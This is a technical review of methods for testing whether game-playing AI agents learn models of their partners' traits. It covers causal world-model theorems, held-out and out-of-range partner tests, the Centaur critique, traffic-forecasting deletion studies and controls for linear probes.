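*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision in an environment that may shift, for example through a change that fixes a variable at some value. A causal model of that environment specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. The paper proves that if the agent chooses optimally after every such shift and every random mixture of shifts, then in almost all environments its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its reward. Nearly optimal choices determine it approximately.

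A simplified coin game shows how this could work for a trait. The ego agent picks red or blue and earns 1 if its partner goes for the other colour. A partner that wants red goes for red with probability 0.9, and one that wants blue does so with probability 0.2. Mixing two shifts makes the partner want red with probability p and otherwise forces it to take blue. The partner then takes red with probability 0.9p, so the ego agent's best choice changes from red to blue when 0.9p = 0.5, or p = 5/9. Anyone who sees the agent switch at that point can divide 0.5 by 5/9 to recover the 0.9. A similar mixture reveals the 0.2. The agent's choices are therefore enough to work out how what the partner wants affects what it does.

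The theorem can cover traits, then, but its assumptions are far from ordinary training:

- The agent must cope with every mixture of shifts, including changes to what the partner wants and to each step between wanting and acting.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred, whereas an ego agent usually has to find out what its partner is like.
- The agent's decision must not affect its reward by changing the environment, which rules out partners that react to it.

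*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed the last restriction and demonstrated its method in environments with several agents. The exceptions behind "almost all" also matter for partners. A trait that makes the ego agent's reward more variable without changing its average can have no effect on the agent's choices, because the best decision is the same whatever the trait.

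Causes are harder to separate when several agents act together. *MetaMind* (2026) notes that the same change in what an agent observes can fit several explanations of which agent caused it. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) proves that, under a certain condition, records of joint play still reveal the effects of actions, so a learner can separate the physics of the environment from the agents' intent. The learner's errors shrink as the interventions become stronger. Knowing the physics helps a learner judge the agents' intent but is not enough to determine it.

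Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible. They prove that its choices then determine the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

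The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose that after each defection, a partner retaliates for one round with probability P and otherwise keeps cooperating. The agent's first action commits it either to "at most k of my next n defections meet with retaliation" or to "more than k do". As k rises, a competent agent switches from the second to the first near k = nP, so the switch point gives an estimate of P. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045 if P is 0.1 and at most 0.075 if P is 0.5, so the agent's choices would clearly distinguish a lenient partner from a strict one.

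In this example the partner is part of the environment, so the agent's choices reveal the partner's policy but not why the partner retaliates. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, which is false if the partner has a hidden trait; that transition probabilities never change, which is false if the partner learns; and that every state is reachable from every other, which is false if the partner never forgives. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain any model of the transitions, however well it performs.

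The two theorems together imply that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to cope with new goals, because it can cope with new goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. Giving an ego agent many goals while its partners stay the same therefore probably teaches it less about traits than changing the partners and their circumstances.

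Work from 2026 has begun to address hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result about goals to partially observed environments and to less general agents. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent's memory must distinguish. The method turns predictions into bets and measures regret, the share of the best possible chance of success that the agent fails to achieve.

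Suppose an ego agent has played long enough to know whether its partner is the lenient one, with P = 0.1, or the strict one, with P = 0.5. It must bet on whether the partner will retaliate at least once after the next two defections. Betting "no" wins with probability 0.81 against the lenient partner, and betting "yes" wins with probability 0.75 against the strict one. An agent whose memory has merged the two histories must bet the same way in both cases. If the partners are equally common, its best policy is always to bet "no". This loses nothing against the lenient partner, but it reduces the probability of winning against the strict one from 0.75 to 0.25, a loss of two thirds. Its average regret is therefore one third, so any agent with lower regret on this bet must remember which partner it has.

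The agent doesn't need to remember if no task depends on how the partner reacts to defection. Nayebi accepts that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states its goals never test. Even under a wide range of tests, an agent needs only the distinctions that change a prediction. An agent that had met the cautious partner and the pessimist only in gambles on X or nothing could treat them as the same partner and incur no regret.

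## Testing with new partners and new games

A good score shows that an ego agent knows its partner's trait only if an agent without that knowledge would have scored worse. Researchers can arrange this by changing the partner, the game, or the clues that accompanied the trait in training. The table lists six such tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Explanation it excludes | How an agent could still pass without knowing the trait |
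|---|---|---|
| New episodes with known partners | It memorised particular games | It recognises the partner |
| Held-out partners from the same source | It knows only a list of partners | It treats the newcomer as the most similar known partner |
| Trait values outside the training range | It picks the most similar known partner | The right reply is the same as inside the range |
| Partner swapped mid-episode | It plays one fixed strategy, or never revises its first judgement | It tracks the partner's last few moves |
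| Same partner in a new game | It knows habits tied to one game | It learned which habits go together across the two games |
| Cue and trait in opposition | It relies on that cue | It relies on another cue |

### Known partners and near copies

The weakest test pairs the ego agent with its training partners in new episodes, with new starting positions and a new arrangement of coins or ingredients. An agent that passes has not simply memorised how particular games went, provided that the random-number generator does not repeat layouts from training. The agent can still pass by recognising a partner it already knows.

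The usual next step is to test the agent with partners kept out of training. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) trained ten partners for Overcooked with randomly altered rewards, so that each would cook differently, and made ten more the same way for testing. They argue that the test partners follow different strategies because their rewards differ, but in one kitchen the training partners fell into only three groups. If a method produces three equally common kinds of partner, the chance that a given kind is missing from ten training partners is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, so about 98% of test partners would be of a kind already seen in training.

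Leakage can be more direct. Some researchers save copies of one network at the start, middle and end of its training to get partners of different skill levels. If one copy is used for training and another for testing, the held-out partner may share many habits with one the agent trained with. Reusing a random seed can reproduce a partner exactly, and even a different seed can produce the same strategy.

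Ni and colleagues measure how alike two pairs of cooks are by exchanging their members, which researchers call cross-play. If A₁ and A₂ trained together, and B₁ and B₂ trained together, the similarity is

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}$$

where J is a pair's average score. If the original pairs score 200 and 160 and the mixed pairs score 90 each, s is 180/360, or 0.5. Ni and colleagues used s to group their training partners. It could also serve to check a split: find each test partner's closest match in the training set, then hold out whole groups instead of individuals. The measure is imperfect, because two flexible cooks may work well together despite having quite different habits.

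Jing, Li and colleagues, in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, used a harder split between training and test opponents in predator-prey, foraging and Overcooked. Ego agents trained with 30 opponents (teammates, in Overcooked), then met either the same 30 or one of three unfamiliar sets, each stronger than the last. The opponent changed every ten episodes without notice. One of the agents tested saw only its own current observation and had no information about its opponent. It learned by imitating agents trained to respond as well as possible to each training opponent.

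LIAM, MeLIBA and an older method called DRON did better than the imitator during training, but often did worse against unfamiliar opponents. Using an embedding of an unfamiliar opponent can give worse results than using none, probably because the embedding takes values that did not occur in the policy's training. Jing and colleagues' own method, IOM, consistently beat the imitator. Both learned by copying good responses, but IOM also used the opponent's earlier moves, so this comparison is fairer and suggests that information about the opponent helped. Training against more varied opponents generally improved the results of all methods.

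### Private conventions

Partners from one source can also be too different from each other. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about colour or number. Agents that learn by playing with each other develop private codes, in which a hint about red might also mean "play your newest card". Such agents can score almost perfectly together yet fail with agents from another run of the same algorithm, because their codes don't match.

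Other-Play (2020) addressed this by relabelling the colours differently for each player during training, so that no code could depend on a particular colour. Off-Belief Learning (2021) trained agents to interpret a partner's moves as if the partner had no private code. Ni and colleagues cite both as methods designed to raise cross-play scores. Because both do so by preventing arbitrary codes, an agent can do well in cross-play without working out what its partner is like.

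In a small signalling game from Ni and colleagues, we can calculate how much a model of the partner adds to a player's score. In each of 16 rounds, a sender sees a random number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four signals. The receiver sees the signal and either guesses the number, for 1 point if right and −1 if wrong, or passes for 0. The true number then appears. If the sender always uses one signal per number, the receiver's expected totals are as follows.

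| Receiver's strategy with an unfamiliar sender | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Knows the sender's code from the start | 16 |
| Passes on unknown signals and learns the code | 13 |
| Always passes | 0 |
| Uses a code learned with some other sender | −8 |

Two random codes agree on one number in four on average, so each round is worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which explains the last figure. The receiver that always passes doesn't model its partners at all, yet it does much better than one that relies on a former partner's code.

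Ni and colleagues found that a single receiver trained with many senders fell behind as the number of senders grew. They attribute this to a "static generalist" policy, which does acceptably with all partners without adapting to any of them. Their alternative trains one policy for each group of similar partners, predicts a new partner's intentions, and switches to the policy for the group that best fits the predictions. In Overcooked, it matched or beat the single policy in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks had a restricted view.

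The word "intentions" is too strong for this result. The predictions covered 44 events, such as picking up an onion from a particular pile. When Ni and colleagues replaced these events with the six basic actions a cook can take, performance fell only a little. Recognising a group of partners by their next moves apparently works almost as well as recognising it by their immediate goals.

### Beyond the training range

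Testing an agent with a partner whose trait is more extreme than any in training should reveal whether the agent only matches new partners to the most similar one from training. Ostrow, Yang and Seo, in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, trained a recurrent network on matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The network trained against 310 scripted opponents from three families and then played 193 from other families.

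Some opponents, with probability p, kept a winning choice and changed a losing one. In training p lay between 0.3 and 0.7, but the network also performed well when p was below 0.3. This result is weaker than it looks, because the best reply is to repeat one's own last choice whenever p is below one half and to change it whenever p is above. An agent that has learned the best reply at 0.3 can use the same reply at 0.1, where the opponent is also easier to recognise.

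A better test uses a game in which the best reply keeps changing with the trait. Suppose that the partner holds an even gamble on 100 or nothing and values money by raising it to the power α. The ego agent can offer a fixed payment for the gamble, and the partner accepts anything above

$$100\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If the training partners had α between 0.5 and 0.8, an ego agent that treats a new partner as the training partner with the closest α makes errors that are easy to spot.

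| Partner's α | Lowest acceptable payment | Offer based on the nearest training partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 25 | Pays about 15 too much |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | Correct |
| 0.8 | 42 | 42 | Correct |
| 0.9 | 46.3 | 42 | Partner refuses |

Ostrow and colleagues also checked how their network handled the 193 new opponents. For 129 of them, its memory state was close to its state for a particular training opponent, so the network seems to have reused a strategy it already had. Most of the new opponents were therefore not very new to the network, even though the experimenters classed them as belonging to new families. For 42, the memory state resembled neither the state for any single training opponent nor the state for the best-fitting member of a training family.

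### A change of partner

Swapping the partner mid-episode tests whether the ego agent revises its judgement of its partner. Ostrow and colleagues' network recovered within 20 moves of a swap. Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen agent reassigned the work when its partner's strengths reversed. Researchers can use the same design on language-model agents by switching the opponent's strategy.

The most likely unintended clue to a partner change is its timing. Ostrow and colleagues changed the opponent every 150 moves during training, and a network with memory could learn to expect a change at that point. Swapping partners at random moments removes this clue. Sham swaps, which replace the partner with an identical copy, also help, because an agent that responds to the interruption itself will change its play then too.

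Quick recovery is little evidence that an agent has learned traits, though, because an agent that expects its partner to repeat its last move adapts after a single step. It is more informative to swap in a partner with the same trait but different habits, such as another cautious player that takes longer routes. An ego agent that tracks caution should keep making the same offers, while one that tracks habits may change them.

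### The same partner in another game

Habits tied to particular moves are useless in a game with different moves. Psychologists used this fact in two online experiments to test what people learn about an opponent. In the first experiment, 52 people played three games against the same computer program, with 50 rounds of each. They played rock-paper-scissors, then fire-water-grass, which has the same structure with different names for the moves. In the third game, players chose a number from 1 to 5 and won by choosing exactly one more than the opponent, with 1 beating 5.

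Some people played against a "level-1" program, which chose the move that would win if they repeated their last move. Others played against a "level-2" program, which chose the move that would win if they tried to beat its last move. Both programs played at random 10% of the time. Someone who has learned that "this opponent tries to beat my last move" can apply this to a game of fire, water and grass, but someone who has learned only that scissors usually wins after rock cannot.

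In the second experiment, 50 people played against both programs in every game, and a penalty shootout replaced the number game. The table gives average scores for rounds 2 to 6 of each game, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Random play would average 0, after an adjustment to the shootout scores. A player who knew the program perfectly would average 0.9 in the first two games.

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Fire-water-grass | Third game |
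|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Second experiment, first program met | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Second experiment, other program | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

People had an advantage from the start of the later games, before they could have learned much from those games, though it was well short of perfect. The 0.06 and 0.07 in the first column could be chance, but the 0.14 probably isn't. It comes from people's first meeting with that program, so they may have learned something about how such programs behave in general. Scores did not reliably rise from the first program to the second within a game, which counts against a large effect of practice. However, a group that met an unfamiliar program in the later games would have settled the question.

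Across all the experiments, a learning rule that repeats rewarding moves described more people than a model that infers the opponent's level of reasoning. But the inference model fitted better early in the later games. People seem to have started these games using what they knew of the opponent, then switched to the simpler method once they had enough experience. An average over all 50 rounds could have hidden this transfer.

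For artificial agents, a researcher can measure transfer over the first few moves of the new game as

$$T=R(\text{after playing this partner})-R(\text{after playing a different partner})$$

where R is the ego agent's reward in the new game and both earlier histories come from the old one. General practice raises both terms equally, so it cancels out. The ego agent must already know how to play the new game, or a failure may show only that it doesn't know the rules. The partner must be absent from training in both games, because otherwise its identity could link them.

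The ego agent could still pass without capturing a real trait. If it met many other partners in both games, it may have learned that those who stay close to the walls in one tend to refuse gambles in the other, and it could use that correlation to predict a partner's choices. One way to prevent this is to teach it the new game with partners that it never meets elsewhere, so that its training includes no partner who plays both games.

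### Setting a cue against the trait

The most demanding test separates the trait from a cue that accompanied it in training. Suppose cautious partners usually moved slowly and bold ones usually moved fast. The researcher builds partners that are cautious and fast, or bold and slow, and checks whether the ego agent responds to the trait or the speed. This is simple if the partner's program sets trait and speed separately. Other cues can still reveal the trait, for instance if cautious partners also keep to the edge of the map, so the researcher should vary these independently too.

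An agent may follow the cue at first for good reasons. Suppose that speed matched the trait in 95% of training partners, that cautious and bold partners were equally common, and that each choice between a gamble and a safe payment matches the trait with probability 0.8. For an ideal observer that sees a fast partner take the safe payment n times in a row, the odds that the partner is cautious are

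$$\frac{P(\text{cautious})}{P(\text{bold})}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{n}=\frac{4^{n}}{19}$$

After two choices, the odds of "cautious" to "bold" are 16 to 19, so the observer should still guess "bold". After three, they are 64 to 19, so it should guess "cautious". A test that stopped after two choices would fail even the best possible learner. The test should check whether the ego agent changes its guess as evidence builds up, because an agent that relies on speed alone never will.

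### Deleting irrelevant road users

Removing a cue is often easier than reversing it. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) removed cues from the input to networks that forecast a self-driving car's path from the road layout and the movements of surrounding traffic. Five people labelled each recorded scene, and a road user counted as relevant if any of them thought it influenced the car. Only 13% of road users were relevant. The researchers deleted the rest, which should have left the correct forecast unchanged.

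The deletion changed the forecasts considerably. For one network, MultiPath++, the error in each scene rose or fell by an average of 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original average error. Its average error across all scenes rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because improvements in some scenes largely cancelled out worse forecasts in others. Across six trained models, the average change per scene ranged from 25% to 38% of the original error.

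Deleting the relevant road users changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones. To explain the sensitivity to irrelevant road users, Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the networks may have overfitted to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or used other vehicles to infer where the road runs. Nearly empty scenes may also have been rare in training, in which case the test partly measured how the networks perform in unusual scenes. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the sensitivity somewhat.

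In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) dispute the test itself. The labellers did not have to consider indirect influence, such as a car far ahead that makes the next one brake. People who are each judged irrelevant can also matter as a group. When Rahimi and colleagues reran simulated crowd scenes with more than two "irrelevant" neighbours removed, the main pedestrian often took a different path.

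When Rahimi and colleagues removed one pedestrian at a time, six forecasting models had average errors of 0.02 to 0.05 in estimating the effect of irrelevant neighbours, and 0.33 to 0.72 for relevant ones. The researchers conclude that the models are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that the models' main weakness is underestimating real influences, especially indirect ones. A model that ignored everybody would have no error for irrelevant neighbours, so the low errors there are less reassuring than they appear.

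In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) deleted road users from recorded traffic. Deleting irrelevant ones changed the forecasting error of two newer networks by 12.7% and 17.0%, and deleting relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. They also trained one forecasting network five times on the same data with different random seeds, and calculated whether each road user improved or worsened each version's forecast. The results matched across versions about as often as chance would predict, although each version's own results were consistent. The training data had evidently not determined which road users the network would rely on. An ego agent may therefore pass a test because of a lucky seed, so researchers should repeat the whole test with several separately trained copies.

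### The dispute over Centaur

A similar question arose about Centaur, a large language model that Marcel Binz's team adapted to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. Its training data contain over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the task and a record of what the participant has done so far.

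Binz's team reported that Centaur predicted new participants' behavior better than models psychologists designed for particular tasks. It also generalized to new cover stories, changes to a task's structure and entirely new domains. Under the six tests, new participants in familiar experiments are held-out partners from the same source. The new domains are a stronger test, but none of these checks shows whether Centaur can learn about a person in one experiment and predict that person's behavior in another.

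*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested the model on the four tasks it had predicted best, with three alterations:

- Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks.
- With only the sequence of choices left, and no description of anything, it beat them on two.
- With a false instruction always to choose the letter J, it again beat them on all four, although following the instruction would have made its predictions much worse.

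The paper concludes that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns instead of understanding the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* identifies a likely pattern: people's choices depend on their own previous choices. It reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from this dependence, and that Centaur does worse than the psychologists' models on some tasks when the history of choices is removed.

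These experiments weaken the case that Centaur's high scores reflect an understanding of the tasks. But its predictions were significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so the experiments don't show that it ignores the tasks. The critics' standard is also too strict in places. They expected a model that understood the task to fall to chance without the instructions, but such a model could still legitimately use real regularities in behaviour to predict choices. For example, if a person repeats the last choice 70% of the time, a predictor that uses only this fact has an average loss of 0.61, against 0.69 for guessing between two options.

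A similar objection applies to the false instruction. Centaur's task is to predict a person's choices, and the record shows that person repeatedly choosing letters other than J. The best prediction is that this will continue, regardless of the instruction. Only the first few choices, before the record contradicts the instruction, could show whether the instruction affected Centaur's predictions.

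Another useful check would be to have the model generate a whole sequence of choices itself. A model that sees a person's real choices so far can do well by continuing them, but it has no such guide when it generates the whole sequence. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differed considerably from human ones in tests by Bowers and colleagues. A commentary titled *Centaur* objects more broadly that the model never faced severe tests of the effects that matter to psychological theory.

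### Separating the agent model from the policy

Centaur and the traffic forecasters only predict, so when they fail, their predictions are wrong. An ego agent also has to act, so it can judge its partner correctly and still play badly. In the simulated kitchen, for example, it might recognise that a new partner is extremely slow at both jobs. But if every training partner was good at one job, the agent may never have learned to do all the work itself.

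To find out whether a failure comes from the partner model or the policy, a researcher can train a second agent that receives the partner's true trait as an extra input, and give it the same test. If this informed agent also fails, better knowledge of the partner would not have been enough, and the policy is the more likely cause. The comparison works best with frozen partners. When partners keep learning, giving an agent information about them can completely change the outcome of training. Weis and colleagues found that their informed agents ended in mutual defection.

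When the ego agent succeeds, it should instead be compared with a "blind" agent that trains with the same partners but cannot remember what they do. If the blind agent plays just as well, the ego agent's success is not evidence that it has learned an agent model. The blind agent must be blind throughout training. A network that suddenly loses its memory may play badly only because it has never played without it, much as a traffic forecaster may predict poorly in an unusually empty scene.

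The two comparisons combine into one figure:

$$\text{share}=\frac{R_{\text{ego}}-R_{\text{blind}}}{R_{\text{informed}}-R_{\text{blind}}}$$

In the signalling game, a receiver that learns the code earns 13, a blind one can earn at most 0, and one that knows the code from the start earns 16. The share is 13/16, or 81%, and the missing 19% is what the receiver loses while learning the code. The share means little if the informed and blind agents score almost the same, because knowing the partner then makes little difference. Something similar may be true of many traffic scenes. The network that Jost and colleagues trained five times had an average error of 1.05 metres with all the surrounding road users in view, and only 1.12 metres with none of them.

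## Reading a trait from the network, and the controls this needs

An ego agent's score can show that it benefits from remembering its partners, but not what it remembers about them. To find out, researchers usually train a probe to predict the partner's trait from the network's internal activity. If the predictions are accurate, the activity contains information about the trait, which is one of the four conditions for representing it. But a probe can also predict well for less interesting reasons, so a probing study needs controls that rule them out.

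### How a linear probe works

The researchers freeze the trained ego agent, let it play with partners whose traits they know, and record its activity. Each episode then supplies a list of numbers h, such as the 128 numbers in the kitchen agent's memory, and a label y, such as the partner's speed. A linear probe gives each possible label k the probability

$$P(y=k\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}{\sum_j\exp(w_j\cdot h+b_j)}$$

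where w_k is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b_k is a constant. Training adjusts these values until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. With 128 numbers and six possible speeds, there are 6 × 128 + 6 = 774 values to adjust. The researchers then count how often the probe is right about episodes that played no part in its training.

A linear probe can only add up weighted evidence, which is useful because it limits how much inference the probe can do itself. Suppose one number in the ego agent's memory is +1 if the partner went left and −1 if it went right. Another is +1 if the red coin lay on the left and −1 if it lay on the right. The partner went for red if the two numbers have the same sign, and for blue otherwise. No weighted sum can separate the four combinations correctly, and if they are equally common, a linear probe gives red and blue a probability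 of 50% each in every case. A probe with a hidden layer could combine the two numbers and identify the partner's choice every time, even if the ego agent had only recorded what happened and never inferred the choice.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much a powerful probe can do on its own. They trained probes to identify which of 45 part-of-speech categories each word belonged to, using the activity of ELMo, a language network. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these random categories, so a probe could only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its category. The difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks is its selectivity.

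| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with the large hidden layer scored a tenth of a percentage point higher than the linear probe on the real task and over 21 points higher on the random one. Its high score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

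### Controls for a partner probe

The same worry applies to partners as to words, and agents that act raise another. The table lists five controls and the results that should make a researcher suspicious.

| Control | Warning sign | Likely source of the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the network before training | The probe does as well on the copy | Traces that observations leave in any network |
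| Random labels, one per partner | The probe learns these too | Recognition of individual partners |
| A probe on the ego agent's inputs | It does as well | Information that was already easy to read |
| A probe on the ego agent's own actions | It does as well | The ego agent's decisions |
| Partners kept out of the probe's training | Accuracy drops | Labels memorised for particular partners |

An untrained network is a demanding baseline because a recurrent network mixes its observations into its memory even when its weights are random. A partner that acts often therefore leaves a different trace from one that acts rarely. When Hewitt and Liang probed a network with an untrained recurrent part, the linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy, against 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. The gap in selectivity was larger, with 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained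 layers, which suggests that probes on the trained layers depended less on recognising words. An untrained game-playing agent plays badly and so sees different situations from the trained one. Feeding the trained agent's recorded observations through the untrained copy makes the comparison fairer.

For the random-label control, each partner needs one label that stays the same in all its episodes. If every episode gets its own random label, a probe will score at chance on new episodes however much it has memorised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises Hewitt and Liang's design because it can produce a trivial task that a pure memoriser solves best. That suits the partner control, which is meant to measure how much a probe can memorise. A more important drawback here is that an ego agent may represent a trait well and also tell its partners apart, in which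 case the probe will succeed on both tasks and its selectivity will be low. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive because the probe may have relied on the property or on something that accompanied it.

Shuffled labels can also test whether a probe relies only on a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed language models' hidden states at different points in their written reasoning, where a state's position gave a clue to the right label. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and label but removed any other link between state and label. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels. If cautious partners usually move slowly, a researcher can shuffle the "cautious" and "bold" labels among the slow partners,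 and separately among the fast ones. A probe that only detects speed will do equally well with the real and the shuffled labels.

Keeping whole partners out of the probe's training is the most direct remedy for memorised labels. It also makes random-label controls unnecessary, because a probe can't predict the random label of an unfamiliar partner better than chance. But the strength of the evidence then depends more on the number of partners than on the number of episodes. With a two-valued trait and nine held-out partners, guessing gets at least seven right 9% of the time and at least eight right 2% of the time. Recording twenty episodes per partner helps little, because a probe that misjudges a partner once will probably do so again. Rotating the held-out group so that every partner is held out once makes better use of a small population.

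### What the inputs already reveal

A network cannot know more about its partner than its history of play reveals. If Z is the trait, h the memory and H the full history of what the ego agent has observed and done, then

$$I(Z;h)\le I(Z;H)$$

where I is mutual information. Training can only preserve information about the trait and make it easier to use. A probe should therefore outperform a sensible reading of the inputs before anyone credits the network with an inference.

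*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) shows why a probe needs controls. Mohan trained an agent to play Indian rummy, a card game in which each player holds 13 hidden cards. A linear probe on 256 numbers in the network ranked all 52 cards by how likely the opponent was to hold them. Its top 13 cards included 47.2% of the opponent's hand on average, compared with 24.9% for random guessing. A simple card counter, which treats all cards not known to be elsewhere as equally likely, reached 37.3%, so it accounts for more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Mohan attributes the rest to what the network learned from the opponent's draws and discards. That may be right, but the network's input lists every card the opponent has picked up from the face-up pile and not yet discarded. A card counter that used this list would also have done better, so the comparison doesn't show how much the network inferred.

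Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the stricter comparison in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They divided the area around a car into 64 squares and trained linear probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They then subtracted the score of a probe trained on the raw inputs from each probe's score. For a network that imitated recorded driving, the difference grew until training covered about 10,000 scenes, then levelled off. The improvement was clearest for easy cases, such as vehicles driving straight, and much smaller for vehicles turning or reversing.

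The average scores also hid a failure. Before collisions, the probe's signal for the area near the car became strong only in the last second, too late for the car to avoid the crash. A partner probe can mislead in the same way if it reads a trait at the end of an episode, after the decisions that depended on that trait. Researchers should also report the probe's accuracy when the ego agent has to choose.

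The ego agent's own actions need a separate control because the agent's memory holds its decisions as well as its evidence. If a kitchen agent has decided that its partner should serve, a probe may pick up that decision and output that the partner serves quickly. Suppose the partner's waiting times for two jobs are drawn independently from five equally likely values, and the ego agent always assigns the partner the job with the shorter wait, choosing at random in a tie. A probe that used only the assignment could predict the shortest possible wait for the assigned job and the longest for the other. It would be exactly right for each job in 36% of cases, against 20% by chance. The assignment does carry information about the partner, but 36% accuracy would not show that the memory stores a speed.

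### The kitchen study

Mon-Williams and colleagues designed their kitchen so that the ego agent would benefit from knowing its partner. In training, each partner's two waiting times, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving soup, came from the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. In testing, they came from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. The ego agent always had a waiting time of 2 and could tell its partner at every step which job to do. Faster ego agents settled on a way of playing that didn't depend on the partner, and slower ones struggled to learn at all.

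The researchers describe the test partners as unseen, which is true of most of them. The test values allow 25 pairs of waiting times, and 16 include a value outside the training range. But the values 2 and 3 were used in both training and testing, so four pairs could also have occurred in training.

Three comparison agents each lacked something that might have been necessary for modelling partners.

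| Ego agent | Memory | Partners in training | Can assign jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Yes | Varied | Yes |
| Feedforward | No | Varied | Yes |
| Single-partner | Yes | One | Yes |
| Non-influential | Yes | Varied | No |

Across five kitchen layouts, the full version delivered more soup than the feedforward and single-partner agents. It also matched partners to jobs better. The faster a partner was at one job relative to the other, the more time that partner spent on it. The feedforward agent could see the kitchen but could not remember what its partner had done, so its lower score suggests that memory of the partner helped. For each layout, the researchers trained every type of agent five times and kept the best run, so the results show what such agents can learn at best, and a typical run may learn less.

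In a separate experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an agent in 600-step episodes, half of which included a change of partner at a random point in the middle part of the episode. They then tested it in three layouts with a change at step 300, always to a partner with the opposite strengths. The agent reassigned the work, and soup production recovered. Because the timing varied in training, the agent could not rely on the change coming at a known step. However, it could have succeeded with a rule such as "change the partner's job when deliveries slow down", because the right response was always to reverse the assignment. Testing a change to a partner that was slower at both jobs would have distinguished this rule from a new assessment of the partner.

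The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which had memory but saw only their own square, the direction they faced and what they were holding. (The memoryless agents proposed earlier as a comparison for any partner model are blind in a different sense.) The partners only prepared ingredients, and their skill depended on how often they acted at random. In testing, this was either 0 to 10% or 90 to 100% of the time. The blind agents delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

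Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents modelled their partners. The comparison with 5.8 supports this because it shows the benefit of training with varied partners. The comparison with 1.08 is less relevant, because an agent that sees one square needs memory for many things besides its partner. Every test partner was either very good or very bad, so the agents only had to tell useful help from useless help.

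### What the kitchen probe leaves open

The researchers fitted linear probes to predict each of the partner's two speeds from the agent's memory, averaged over the episode so far. The probes became more accurate during the episode for all the recurrent agents and were most accurate for the full version. The non-influential agents' memories contained significantly less information about partners' speeds, even less than the memories of agents that had trained with only one partner.

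Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that agents learn to model partners when they can influence what partners do. That is plausible, since an agent that can't assign jobs has less use for knowing who is good at what. But the agents also differed in other ways. Those that could assign jobs held their own assignments in memory, which a probe could exploit as described above. They could also switch the partner between jobs and see both speeds early. The non-influential agents' partner changed jobs only once, apparently halfway through the episode, so they couldn't have seen its speed at the second job before then. A probe on each agent's own actions, and one on its inputs, would show how much of the gap these differences explain.

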